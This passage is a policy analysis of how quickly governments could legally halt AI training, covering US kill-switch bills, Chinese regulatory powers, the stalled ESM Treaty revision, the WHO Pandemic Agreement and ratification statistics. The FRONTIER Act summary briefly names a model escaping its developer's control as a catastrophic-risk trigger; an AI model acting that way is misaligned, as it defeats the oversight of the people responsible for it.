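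### The bills before Congress

As of early December 2026, Congress had not passed any law that would let the government order a developer to stop training, but several proposals would do so. The summaries below draw on the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026); *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), a report reproduced by the same office; the comparison in Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026); and Barrett's *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

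| Proposal | Power most relevant to a halt |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Homeland Security Department could order emergency action, and developers would have to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their models |
| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development of a dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders, and a government testing centre could require limits on how fast capabilities grow |
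| MONITOR Act | Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| Senator Sanders's bill | A permanent ban on superintelligence, enforced by a new department |

The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most detailed. Under the version introduced in July, the Commerce Secretary could suspend work on a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026). This means, roughly, a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The incident would have to involve weapons, certain crimes committed without human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's control.

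A provisional order could last 45 days and could come without warning if the danger were too close to allow any. A final order could last 90 days and be renewed after a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. Under the bill's text (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026), orders would take effect as soon as the developer receives them. Unless it says otherwise, an order would also cover modified versions of the model and new models trained largely on its outputs, which would make it harder for the developer to carry on under another name.

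This power would suit the first weeks after a warning better than a long halt. The Secretary would have to name each developer and model and explain why that model was dangerous. To stop one project for a year, the government would need a provisional order, a final order and three renewals. After several months without training, a judge might well doubt that the danger was still imminent. Other developers could keep training models that the Secretary had not found dangerous. A halt agreed with China would need a rule that applied to every large training run, whether or not anyone had shown that the model was dangerous.

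The SAFE AI Act comes closer to this because its limits on capability growth could apply before a disaster was imminent. Its sponsors call its emergency power "targeted" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Hashim and colleagues think the act is the strongest of the three main bills, but note that most of its measures, apart from the halting orders, would take 18 months to start.

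None of these proposals is close to becoming law. In mid-September Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three AI bills in or on their way to the Senate and no timetable for a vote on any. Unlike treaties, bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to introduce them again.

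### What Chinese authorities can already order

China has regulated AI services more closely than the United States has. Since August 2023, its interim rules on generative AI have required security assessments for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators can suspend a service if its provider seriously breaks the rules. But the rules exempt research and development that companies do not offer to the Chinese public, so they give regulators a much weaker basis for stopping a training run than for suspending a chatbot.

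China's 2015 National Security Law also refers, in very broad terms, to special control measures in a crisis, and the state controls the power grid and owns the main telecommunications companies. Regulators have also acted against large technology companies with little warning. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, they forced the suspension of a share sale by the payments company Ant Group that was expected to be the largest in history.

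If China's leadership ordered the country's main AI companies to stop training, the companies would probably comply within days, whatever the order's legal basis, and would be unlikely to win a case against it. The United States would worry about whether the order had reached military laboratories and local governments' data centres, and whether Beijing had quietly withdrawn it. A published Chinese law banning large training runs would give inspectors a definite rule to check against, though it would not settle these concerns.

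## Agreements that stalled: the revised ESM Treaty and the WHO Pandemic Agreement

Governments have also left important agreements unfinished for years, so the fast cases alone would be misleading. In January 2021, euro area governments signed a revision of the ESM Treaty, which has still not entered into force because Italy has not ratified it. In December 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which is still not open for signature five years later.

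### What the 2021 revision would change

The revision would let the ESM lend to the Single Resolution Fund as well as to governments. Banks pay into the fund, which helps restructure or close failing banks. The ESM would lend to it only as a last resort, an arrangement known as a backstop. Under the ESM's *Agreement Amending the Treaty Establishing the European Stability Mechanism* (2026), the ESM would normally have to decide within 12 hours of a request, or 24 in exceptional cases. Bonini (2026), in *ESM*, puts the backstop at about €80 billion.

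Countries with sound finances could also obtain a precautionary credit line against a shock they had not caused. New government bonds would let investors approve a debt restructuring in a single vote, so holders of one series could no longer block it. Some Italians feared this would make a restructuring of their country's large debt more likely. An ESM staff paper argued that some of the criticism rested on misconceptions.

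Governments prepared the revision without much hurry. They decided in 2017 to strengthen the fund, according to the ESM, and leaders endorsed the backstop in June 2018. Finance ministers agreed on the whole package on 30 November 2020, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, and governments signed the revised treaty two months later.

### Eighteen ratifications out of nineteen

The table compares how many days each country took between signing each of the two treaties and depositing its ratification. The dates for the 2021 agreement come from the entry *Agreement amending the Treaty establishing the European Stability Mechanism* in the Dutch Treaty Database (Verdragenbank). Latvia and Lithuania had not yet adopted the euro in 2012.

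| State | 2012 treaty | 2021 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Slovakia | 148 | 111 |
| Austria | 179 | 152 |
| Latvia | – | 176 |
| Greece | 98 | 194 |
| Malta | 168 | 194 |
| Slovenia | 118 | 231 |
| Luxembourg | 180 | 250 |
| Spain | 151 | 281 |
| Finland | 148 | 306 |
| Netherlands | 162 | 307 |
| Lithuania | – | 309 |
| Cyprus | 147 | 324 |
| Ireland | 181 | 329 |
| Estonia | 244 | 332 |
| Belgium | 145 | 344 |
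| Portugal | 153 | 356 |
| France | 60 | 365 |
| Germany | 238 | 691 |
| Italy | 225 | Not ratified |
| Median of all signatories | 153 | 307 |

Of the 17 original members, only Slovakia and Austria ratified the revised treaty faster than the original. Slovakia, which had held up the temporary fund in 2011, was now the first to ratify. France took six times as long. Germany again waited for its Constitutional Court, which dismissed a complaint against the revision in late 2022.

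The median country took 153 days after signature to ratify the original ESM Treaty in 2012, and 307 days to ratify the 2021 revision. Markets were not panicking in 2021 as they had been in 2012, and the panic may have sped up ratification mainly by prompting governments to set an early deadline. Their 2012 target was 150 days after signature. In 2021 they planned to have the backstop ready by 1 January 2022, which was 339 days after signature. Thirteen countries deposited their ratifications before that date and four more did so within the next four weeks. Most governments seem to have used roughly the time they had, so an early target date might also speed up ratification of an AI halt, at least among governments that already support it.

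### Why every member has to ratify

According to the ESM, the revision enters into force only when all the signatories have deposited their ratifications. The 2012 treaty could enter into force before every signatory had ratified it, but the revision changes the rules of a fund they all already belong to, and under general treaty law an amendment does not normally bind a party that has not accepted it. The fund could hardly operate under two sets of rules, with Italy's capital backing some loans but not others.

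Italy, with almost 18 per cent of the capital, could have blocked the revised ESM Treaty even under the original 90 per cent threshold. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the treaty would have entered into force in December 2022, when Germany deposited its ratification.

New euro area members accept both the existing treaty and the revision. Croatia did so in 2023 and Bulgaria in June 2026, when it became the fund's 21st member, as Radiocor's *Mes* reported. Twenty of the 21 members have accepted the revision.

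### How Italy rejected it

Italy had supported the revision at first. A coalition of the right-wing League and the Five Star Movement was in power when euro area leaders endorsed the outline in December 2018. An Italian ambassador signed the final text on 27 January 2021, the day after Prime Minister Giuseppe Conte resigned. The next government did not get the treaty through parliament. Giorgia Meloni, a long-standing opponent of the fund, became prime minister after the 2022 election.

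Meloni's government did not propose ratifying the revised ESM Treaty, so opposition members introduced two bills to ratify it. In July 2023 the governing parties suspended the debate for four months. FIRSTonline reported that Meloni had wanted a longer delay and that the League had wanted a full year.

The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, voted on 21 December 2023. That morning its budget committee had objected that the bill did not guarantee parliament a say in requests for the fund's help. Opposition members replied that the objection was outside the committee's remit and that the finance ministry had just ruled out the risk to public money the committee had raised. The exchanges are in the official record, Camera dei Deputati's *Resoconto stenografico* (2023).

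The Chamber rejected the bill's first article, which authorised ratification, by 184 votes to 72, with 44 abstentions (Bonini 2023, *Italian Parliament rejected the ESM reform*). The bill would have lost even if everyone who abstained had voted for it. The rest of the bill fell with the first article. Meloni's Brothers of Italy and the League voted against, while Forza Italia, a more pro-European governing party, abstained (L'Unione Sarda, *Mes, the Chamber rejects the ratification of the treaty*). The Five Star Movement also voted against, although its leader, Conte, had been prime minister at the time of the 2018 summit.

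The opponents' reasons had little to do with the details of the backstop. Alberto Bagnai of the League blamed earlier rescue programmes for closing Greek hospitals and driving people to emigrate, and argued that the treaty still reflected the same austerity. Matteo Salvini, the League's leader, said Italian pensioners and workers would no longer risk paying for foreign banks. Andrea Orsini of Forza Italia said the existing fund would keep working under its old rules and that the opposition had forced a hasty vote to embarrass the government. Luigi Marattin, who had sponsored one of the ratification bills, accused politicians of misleading the public for years with claims such as that the fund was a private bank. He also suggested that the vote might be retaliation for the way France and Germany had settled new EU deficit rules the day before.

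The Chamber could have considered a new bill after six months, but by 5 December 2026, 2,138 days after signing the revised treaty, Italy had still not ratified it. In May 2026 EU officials told Bonini that it would be unwise to press a country approaching an election, which is due in 2027. In June Kyriakos Pierrakakis, who chairs the euro area finance ministers, called Italy's refusal a missed opportunity but said the existing treaty let the fund do its job, Radiocor reported. The fund's head, Pierre Gramegna, called for ratification again on 9 November, and Radiocor saw no sign that Italy intended to comply.

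### What else had changed in Italy since 2012

The original and revised ESM treaties are unusually easy to compare because they involve the same institution and most of the same members. But crisis pressure was not the only difference between the two ratifications, especially in Italy.

In 2012 Mario Monti, an economist without a party, led a government with a very large parliamentary majority. Francesco Filini of Brothers of Italy pointed out to the Chamber in 2023 that this majority had ratified the original treaty quickly, whereas Conte's outgoing government had signed the revision without a majority behind it. Monti's broad coalition formed because of the debt crisis, so the crisis partly explains this difference.

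Italy also had less reason to ratify the revision than the original 2012 treaty. The 2012 treaty created a permanent fund that Italy was one of the countries most likely to need, and Italy still has that fund without the revision. By 2021 it could also expect large grants and loans from the EU's pandemic recovery programme, and the ESM had a bad reputation because of its association with austerity. No euro area government used the ESM's credit line for health costs during the pandemic.

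Domestic politics explains why Italy refused to ratify the revised ESM Treaty, and the lack of a crisis probably explains why refusing did it so little harm. In *Italy Should Ratify the ESM While it Still Can*, Buti and Vignali (2026) argue that Italy should ratify while markets are calm, much as people should buy insurance while healthy. Their argument is sensible, but calm also removes the pressure to act. Governments would have to approve the backstop before they needed it, as they would with an AI halt ratified in advance. A government that did not want to restrict its AI developers could delay just as easily until a warning came.

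### Five years of pandemic talks

COVID-19 put governments under far more pressure than a banking reform did, but they did not decide to negotiate a treaty until 671 days after the WHO declared an international emergency.

| Event | Date | Days since the decision to negotiate |
|---|---|---|
| WHO members decide to negotiate | 1 December 2021 | 0 |
| WHO publishes the first full draft | 1 February 2023 | 427 |
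| WHO ends the COVID-19 emergency | 5 May 2023 | 520 |
| Members miss the first deadline and extend the talks | 1 June 2024 | 913 |
| United States stops negotiating | 20 January 2025 | 1,146 |
| Negotiators agree on the main text | 16 April 2025 | 1,232 |
| World Health Assembly adopts it | 20 May 2025 | 1,266 |
| Assembly extends the talks on the annex | 22 May 2026 | 1,633 |

When the COVID-19 emergency ended, governments had had a full draft for only 93 days. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of the WHO's members, took another two years to adopt a text and postponed the most disputed part.

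### What governments disagreed about

The main dispute was over what a country should get in return for sharing a dangerous virus. Laboratories need samples of it, or at least its genetic sequence, to develop vaccines. During COVID-19, richer countries bought most of the early doses while many poorer ones waited. A week before the decision to negotiate, South Africa had alerted the world to the Omicron variant, and several governments responded by restricting travel from the region.

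Many developing countries wanted a guaranteed share of vaccines, medicines and tests in exchange for pathogen samples and data. Governments with large drug industries worried that strict conditions would slow research and discourage investment. The adopted WHO Pandemic Agreement aims to give the WHO rapid access to 20 per cent of participating manufacturers' production during a pandemic emergency, at least half of it as a donation, but leaves most of the rules for this system to an annex.

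Negotiators also argued over technology transfer, which means helping other countries make pandemic products such as vaccines. Developing countries wanted firm obligations, while the EU and others insisted that transfers take place only on terms agreed with the companies. European governments wanted stricter duties to monitor diseases in animals, but poorer countries asked who would pay. Negotiators also had to spend time on claims by some politicians and campaigners that the treaty would let the WHO impose lockdowns, a power the final text rules out.

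The pandemic made an agreement more urgent, but it also made bargaining harder and prolonged these disputes, because it had shown each side what it stood to lose. Countries that had waited for vaccines had good reason not to settle for promises, and governments that had secured early doses for their own people knew the value of being free to do so.

### The annex that is holding up signature

States cannot sign or ratify the WHO Pandemic Agreement until the World Health Assembly adopts the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). The agreement then needs 60 ratifications to enter into force, according to *Member States approve WHO Pandemic Agreement in World Health Assembly Committee*, published by PAHO, the WHO's regional body for the Americas.

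The annex was due in May 2026. Negotiators failed to finish it at a session in March and agreed to resume in late April (WHO, 2026). When that session also failed, all the members backed more time, according to Health Policy Watch's *Member States Support Extending Talks on Pandemic Agreement Annex, Propose New ‘Method’*. The new deadline is May 2027.

*PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes the two designs under discussion. The African countries' Federated Model would leave countries in control of the samples and raw data they provide, and a network coordinated by the WHO would give others access. The EU's Hybrid Model would connect existing laboratories and databases through common rules and offer several forms of access. Both would rely on binding contracts and give each sample a permanent identifier so that officials could trace it.

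Governments disagree about when those contracts should become binding. In December 2025 more than 80 states proposed standard contracts that would tie access to enforceable obligations from the start. The EU and other industrialised countries objected to imposing the full requirements at the earliest stage of research, regardless of who the user was or whether a product resulted. They warned that small companies would struggle and that others would look for ways around the system.

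Progress was slow in September. Negotiators were still discussing how to define a "pathogen with pandemic potential" and which laboratories could take part. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that some delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (Health Policy Watch, 2026) reports that one of the agreement's original architects was already warning that delay could endanger the process. Anne-Claire Amprou, a French diplomat who had co-chaired the original negotiations, returned to help lead the talks in November (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

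The latest round ended on 13 November 2026. A co-chair, the Brazilian ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefit-sharing, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) confirms that governments still aim to finish by May. If they do, ratification could then take years. The WHO's tobacco convention, which needed only 40 ratifications, entered into force 622 days after it opened for signature. At that pace, the Pandemic Agreement would take effect in early 2029, more than seven years after governments decided to negotiate it.

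Postponing the hardest question helped governments adopt the main text of the WHO Pandemic Agreement, but it did not bring the agreement closer to binding anyone. In 1963 the nuclear powers left underground tests out of the Partial Test Ban Treaty and brought the rest into force. WHO members instead decided that the agreement could not be signed until they settled the remaining question. Developing countries had good reason to want this condition, since they might otherwise have taken on new duties to monitor and prevent disease before securing anything in return. An agreement to halt AI training could stall in the same way if governments adopted the text but delayed signing until they settled rules on inspections or on sharing the benefits of AI.

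### The effect of the American departure

President Donald Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and to stop negotiating the Pandemic Agreement. The withdrawal took effect a year after formal notice, on 22 January 2026.

The United States had been the WHO's largest government donor and has one of the world's largest drug industries, so its absence limits what the agreement can achieve. American companies could still sign contracts with the WHO, but the agreement would not require their government to support the system.

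It is harder to blame the delay on the United States' departure. Governments missed their first deadline while the United States was still taking part, and they agreed on the main text 86 days after it stopped. In the Assembly's committee, 124 countries voted for the agreement and none against, with 11 abstentions, including Italy's. Governments have since missed the deadline for the annex without American negotiators taking part. The Pandemic Agreement can also enter into force without the United States, since any 60 ratifications are enough.

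### A faster result from the same pandemic

In parallel talks, WHO members did complete one binding reform when they agreed to amend the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on detecting and reporting outbreaks. The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response to COVID-19, wrote in its statement *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) that governments worked "until the last hour" on the amendments in 2024 and again on the Pandemic Agreement in 2025.

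The amendments to the International Health Regulations entered into force on 19 September 2025, 475 days after their adoption. The regulations bind every member that does not object within a set period, and the United States was among those that objected. The Pandemic Agreement needs 60 ratifications, and each government that supports it will have to complete its own. The amendments were also less ambitious than the agreement, so the procedure explains only part of the difference in speed.

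### Urgency and divided interests

Almost all governments had agreed on the text of the revised ESM Treaty, but ratifying it was not urgent. Eighteen ratified it anyway, most of them close to the target date, but nothing forced the last one to follow. The pandemic made the WHO Pandemic Agreement urgent, but governments disagreed about who should pay and who should benefit, and they did not have a text to adopt until two years after the emergency ended.

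No one can know whether an earlier start would have saved the Pandemic Agreement. Governments might have made larger concessions in 2020, when they feared the disease most, or they might have refused to give away vaccines they did not yet have. An AI warning could divide governments in a similar way, since countries with leading developers would have the most to give up and those without any might ask for a share of the benefits in return. If the danger then seemed to pass, for instance because the developer withdrew the system, countries would have less reason to settle those differences.

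## How rare fast ratification is and what the fast cases share

In ordinary times, states often take years to ratify a treaty. Two governments that sign an investment treaty both ratify it within two years only about half the time. In the 1970s and 1980s, European countries took about four years on average to join an environmental treaty. By contrast, the typical NATO member ratified Finland's accession in about 40 days. Such speed is rare, and most of the fast cases had advantages besides crisis pressure.

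### Investment treaties

Bilateral investment treaties, in which two governments promise to protect each other's investors, are useful for measuring ordinary delays. There are thousands of them with similar texts, so differences in ratification speed mostly reflect the countries involved. In *Delayed Ratification*, Haftel and Thompson (2011) studied 2,595 of these treaties, signed by 176 states between 1959 and 2007. They counted the months from signature until both countries had ratified and the treaty was in force.

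About half of the treaties took less than two years. But at the end of 2005 a quarter of all signed investment treaties, more than 600, were still not in force, although some were recent. France and Chad signed one in 1960 that was still not in force in 2007. Japan had brought all 15 of its treaties into force and Hungary 56 of its 58, whereas Brazil had signed 14 and ratified none. Hungary's record is another sign that its long delay over Sweden's NATO membership was a political choice.

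Haftel and Thompson estimated how likely a treaty not yet in force was to enter into force in the next month, and what affected that likelihood. They scored each country's approval procedure from zero, where no legislature votes, to three, where a supermajority must agree. Each treaty got the higher of its two countries' scores, since it cannot enter into force until the slower country approves it. Their model predicted that almost all treaties with a score of zero would be in force within five years, compared with only about half of those with a score of two, which means a simple majority in each of two chambers.

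An alliance between two countries raised the rate of entry into force by 11 per cent, and countries that voted alike in the UN General Assembly also ratified sooner. The members of NATO and the euro area have close ties of this kind, so they would probably have ratified fairly quickly even without a crisis.

### Treaties with many parties

Negotiators have more influence over signature than over ratification. Elsig and Milewicz, in *The Politics of Treaty Signature*, examined 52 treaties concluded between 1990 and 2005 and open to every state. They used the size of a country's mission to the UN in New York as a rough measure of how much the country took part in treaty-making. Each additional diplomat made a country 0.8 to 1.9 per cent more likely to sign a treaty but had no significant effect on ratification. The result was much the same for 13 prominent treaties for which they could count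 the actual delegations.

Elsig and Milewicz argue that diplomats become attached to a text they have helped to write and urge their governments to sign it. Domestic politicians then take over. They give the Terrorist Financing Convention as an example. Signatures roughly tripled in the three months after the attacks of September 2001, but many signatories were slow to ratify.

If many states signed an agreement after an AI emergency, that would therefore be weak evidence that they would ratify it. The US government reduced the risk of signing without ratifying in 1945 by taking leading senators to the San Francisco conference. Elsig and Milewicz counted diplomats, so they could not test whether sending legislators helps.

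Environmental treaties have been slower than investment treaties. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992) examined 61 treaties adopted after 1972 and found that they took an average of 4.2 years from adoption to enter into force for a European country. Treaties on the atmosphere took 2.5 years and those on rivers and seas 5.2, perhaps because campaigners, scientists and the media paid more attention to the atmosphere. An earlier study of 33 international agreements, covering seven decades, had found an average of 5.8 years.

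Korula expected communist governments to ratify faster because their parliaments merely approved what the leadership decided, but found no significant difference between East and West. Ministries and interest groups in the East probably caused delays of their own.

Nazarova (2022), in *Essays on International Environmental Agreements*, found a shorter typical time in a different set of 52 agreements. Half of the ratifications came within three years of adoption. Among states that had not signed, half joined only after seven years. Requiring few ratifications for entry into force did not guarantee speed. Ninety states attended the 1990 conference that adopted a convention on oil pollution, and 21 signed it that day, but the convention took five years to get the 15 ratifications it needed.

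Governments are less likely to ratify strict treaties. Spilker and Koubi (2016), in *The effects of treaty legality and domestic institutional hurdles*, compared 220 environmental treaties across about 160 countries from 1950 to 2000. They classed a treaty as "hard" if it had at least two of three features: quantified targets, monitoring or enforcement, and a dispute settlement procedure. Hard treaties had almost 24 per cent lower odds of ratification. Countries that required a legislative supermajority were also less likely to ratify, but requiring only an ordinary vote made no significant difference.

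It is less clear that inspections themselves deter governments. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022), a survey of this research, describes a study of 200 environmental agreements in which tighter obligations reduced participation but stricter monitoring and enforcement did not. An AI halt would need both a precise limit on training and a way to check it. On this evidence, governments would probably object more to the limit than to the checks.

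### How long the negotiations take

These ratification times leave out the negotiations, which usually take years as well. The averages for multilateral agreements in the table below come from Simonelli's data on the negotiation of 168 agreements (*Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, 2011).

| Kind of agreement | Period measured | Average in years |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 |
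| Multilateral security agreements since 1945, proposed by a great power | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 |
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on strategic nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 |
| First agreements to cover a major category of nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 |
| Regional trade agreements, 1988–2009 | Announcement of talks to agreement | 2.3 |

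The trade figure comes from *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012), which covers 88 agreements and also finds that talks last longer when more countries take part.

Inspection agreements can take even longer. After joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the richer countries without nuclear weapons took an average of 9.4 years to bring a separate inspection agreement into force. Many had no plans for a bomb, so there was often little urgency.

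An ordinary multilateral agreement takes about six years, with three for negotiation and another three for a typical ratification. This is only a rough estimate because the two figures come from different sets of treaties.

### Why the well-known cases mislead

The test ban, the euro rescue funds and Finland's accession to NATO are well known partly because they were quick. Cases chosen for speed cannot show how often crises lead to fast ratification. To measure that, a researcher would have to list crises, including those after which governments signed nothing, and count how many produced a treaty in force within, say, a year, which none of the studies above does.

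Crises only sometimes lead to fast ratification. After Chernobyl, governments brought one convention on sharing information and another on assistance into force within a year, but took more than ten years to bring one on reactor safety into force. The main treaty to come out of COVID-19 is still not open for signature.

The studies of ordinary treaties also leave out failures, so they may make ratification look faster than it is. Korula included only treaties that had entered into force. This excluded the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was still not in force ten years after its adoption. Nazarova's typical times cover only completed ratifications. Haftel and Thompson studied signed treaties, and point out that leaders who expect ratification to fail at home may never sign.

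### The cases side by side

The table below lists the main cases. Negotiating time normally runs from the decision or application that started the process until signature. The other day counts run from signature or from the treaty's opening for signature. Slovakia's figure for the temporary euro fund uses the date of its parliamentary vote. A dash means no median is available.

| Agreement | Negotiating time | Median days to ratify | Last required state | Entry threshold | Burden | Earlier text |
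|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 10 days, after 8 years of talks | 66 (the three required powers) | All three, day 66 | 3 named powers | End all but underground tests | 1962 draft |
| Early Notification Convention, 1986 | 128 days | About 1,100 | Third state, day 0 | Any 3 states | Report accidents | 1985 guidelines |
| Assistance Convention, 1986 | 128 days | – | Third state, day 122 | Any 3 states | Consider requests for help | 1984 guidelines |
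| Terrorist Financing Convention, 1999 | Complete before the attacks | – | 22nd state, 181 days after the attacks | Any 22 states | New crimes, frozen assets | The treaty itself |
| Larger temporary euro fund, 2011 | 49 days | – | Slovakia, day 35 | All 17 members | Higher guarantees | Existing fund's rules |
| ESM Treaty, 2012 | About 410 days | 153 | Germany, day 238 | 90% of capital | Large financial liability | 2011 version |
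| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Several years | More than 165 | No single state; threshold met on day 166 | 55 parties with 55% of emissions | Self-chosen targets | 1992 climate convention |
| EU–UK trade agreement, 2020 | Under 11 months | – | EU, by day 122 | Both sides | Detailed trade rules | Existing EU rules |
| Finland's NATO protocol, 2022 | 48 days | About 40 | Türkiye, day 273 | All 30 members | Defend one more ally | Standard text |
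| Sweden's NATO protocol, 2022 | 48 days | About 40 | Hungary, day 611 | All 31 members | Defend one more ally | Standard text |
| Revised ESM Treaty, 2021 | About 31 months | 307 | Italy, missing after 2,138 days | All members | New lending powers | 2012 treaty |
| WHO Pandemic Agreement | 1,266 days for the main text; annex unfinished | Not yet open | – | Any 60 states | Share samples and vaccines | No full draft for 427 days |

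How quickly a treaty enters into force can differ from how quickly most states ratify it. The Early Notification Convention entered into force quickly even though most states ratified it slowly, and the reverse happened with Sweden's NATO protocol. An AI halt would depend on ratification by the countries where the largest training runs take place, so neither a quick entry into force nor a short median ratification time would be enough.

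The revised ESM Treaty has stalled, but its median ratification time of 307 days is well below the three years typical of the environmental agreements Nazarova studied. Euro area governments seem to ratify treaties with each other fairly quickly even in calm periods. Scarpa's *An empirical analysis of participation in international environmental agreements* likewise reports that regional agreements are two and a half times more likely to be ratified than global ones.

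The best way to estimate the effect of a crisis is to compare treaties within the same group of countries. In the euro area, the median ratification time for the crisis treaty was about half that for its later revision. Among NATO members, it was about three-quarters shorter for the accession of Finland and Sweden than for that of North Macedonia. Other differences between the treaties explain part of these gaps, so the effect of the crises was probably smaller. With cuts of this size, a ratification that normally takes three years would still take nine to eighteen months.

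### Approvals within days: Ukraine and Russia

Ukraine approved an agreement with the United States even faster in 2025. The two governments signed it in Washington on 30 April, setting up a joint fund to invest in Ukraine's minerals and reconstruction. The Ukrainian parliament approved it eight days later by 338 votes to none, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine's Verkhovna Rada ratifies US-Ukraine minerals deal* (2025). President Volodymyr Zelensky signed the ratification law on 12 May, twelve days after signature.

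Ukraine was at war and wanted to keep American support, so its parliament had a strong reason to hurry. But the two governments had needed months of often contentious talks to reach the agreement, as Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine finalizes ratification of US minerals deal* recounts. Even after ratification, the agreement would enter into force only once the two sides had exchanged diplomatic notes, Ukrinform's *Ukrainian Parliament ratifies Ukraine-U.S. minerals deal* (2025) reported. On 26 May a parliamentary committee was still considering the budget law changes needed to carry it out, according to the Verkhovna Rada (2025), Ukraine's parliament.

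Russia was faster still when it annexed parts of Ukraine in 2022. On 30 September President Vladimir Putin signed what Russia called treaties with the Russian-backed heads of four occupied regions. The Constitutional Court approved the treaties on 2 October, the lower house of parliament on 3 October and the upper house on 4 October. Putin had signed the ratification laws by 5 October, according to Meduza's *Putin signs laws annexing Ukrainian regions* (2022). According to the state news agency TASS (2022), the court held that the regions had belonged to Russia since the day of signature, and the treaties applied temporarily from that day.

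Neither the court nor parliament seriously scrutinised the treaties. The lower house recorded more votes in favour than deputies present, according to Meduza's *Russia's State Duma more than unanimous in ratifying annexation treaties* (2022). The upper house voted for them unanimously, according to Inquirer's *Russia's Federation Council ratifies annexation of four Ukrainian regions* (2022). The other side also had no independent government that could hold out for better terms.

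The Russian case shows roughly how fast a legislature can complete the formal steps once the leadership has decided. But such a government is not always quick. More than a third of Russia's 71 investment treaties in Haftel and Thompson's data were not in force. One of these was a treaty with the United States, signed in 1992. The US Senate ratified it promptly, but the oil lobby opposed it in Russia, and almost twenty years after the signing the Russian parliament had still not approved it.

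### How the number of required states changes the odds

Requiring many states to ratify a treaty is risky, as a simple calculation shows. Of NATO's 30 members, 28 ratified Finland's accession within 101 days. If each state required for another treaty had the same 28-in-30 chance of ratifying in that time, and the states decided independently, the chance that all *n* would do so would be (28/30)ⁿ. The last column repeats the calculation with the rate for North Macedonia's accession, which 6 of 29 members ratified within 101 days.

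| Required states | Chance that all ratify within 101 days, at Finland's rate | At North Macedonia's rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 4% |
| 10 | 50% | About 1 in 7 million |
| 30 | 13% | Practically zero |

For 30 states to have an even chance of all ratifying in time, each would need a chance of almost 98 per cent. At Finland's rate, requiring any 27 of the 30 instead of all of them would raise the chance that enough states ratify in time from 13 to 86 per cent.

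States do not decide independently, however, because a crisis affects many of them at once and they influence one another. Bellelli and colleagues cite two studies of that mutual influence. One estimated that it shortened ratification of the Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals by an average of 12 per cent, or 208 days. The other found that a country was up to 80 per cent more likely to ratify an environmental agreement if all its neighbours had.

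If states tend to ratify together, the chance that all of them ratify in time is higher than the calculated 13 per cent, so that figure is probably too low for a group of close allies. In the extreme case, where either all of them ratify in time or none do, the chance would be 28 in 30, or 93 per cent, however many states the treaty required.

Two other features of real negotiations lower the odds. First, some states are less willing than others, which reduces the chance that all will ratify even if the average state's chance stays the same. Suppose that two of the 30 states had only a 50 per cent chance each, and the other 28 had about 96 per cent, slightly more than before. The chance that all would ratify, again assuming independence, would fall from 13 to 9 per cent. Second, governments may wait deliberately. Haftel and Thompson note that holdouts in climate talks have used delay to gain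 leverage over the countries that ratified early. Each new ratification can therefore give holdouts a reason to keep waiting.

The chance that all the required states ratify cannot be higher than the chance that the least willing one does, however their decisions are linked. If China or the United States had a 20 per cent chance of ratifying an AI halt within 101 days, the chance that both would ratify in that time could be at most 20 per cent. The 87 per cent estimate for two states assumes that both are as willing as the typical NATO member was to admit Finland. That assumption is generous, since neither country has ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

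### What could explain the speed

Visible harm can speed ratification, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient. The war in Ukraine, the Chernobyl disaster and the attacks of September 2001 all made governments want agreements they had previously neglected or not needed. COVID-19 did far more visible harm than any of these, yet the treaty it prompted is still unfinished. The Paris Agreement and the EU–UK trade agreement moved quickly without a disaster because governments had a date to meet.

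Korula's findings suggest that what people worry about also matters. Governments joined environmental treaties sooner in countries where more people were very concerned about climate change or the loss of the world's forests, but took longer where more people worried about their local drinking water. These are correlations across about 14 countries, so they are weak evidence. Still, a frightening AI incident might increase concern about jobs or fraud at home more than support for an international treaty.

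An earlier text comes closer to being a necessary condition. Every agreement in the table that entered into force within a year of signature developed from an existing draft, guidelines or rules. The Pandemic Agreement had no full draft for more than a year. But an earlier text is not enough. Few states had ratified the Terrorist Financing Convention before the attacks, and the Soviet Union at first rejected the limited test ban.

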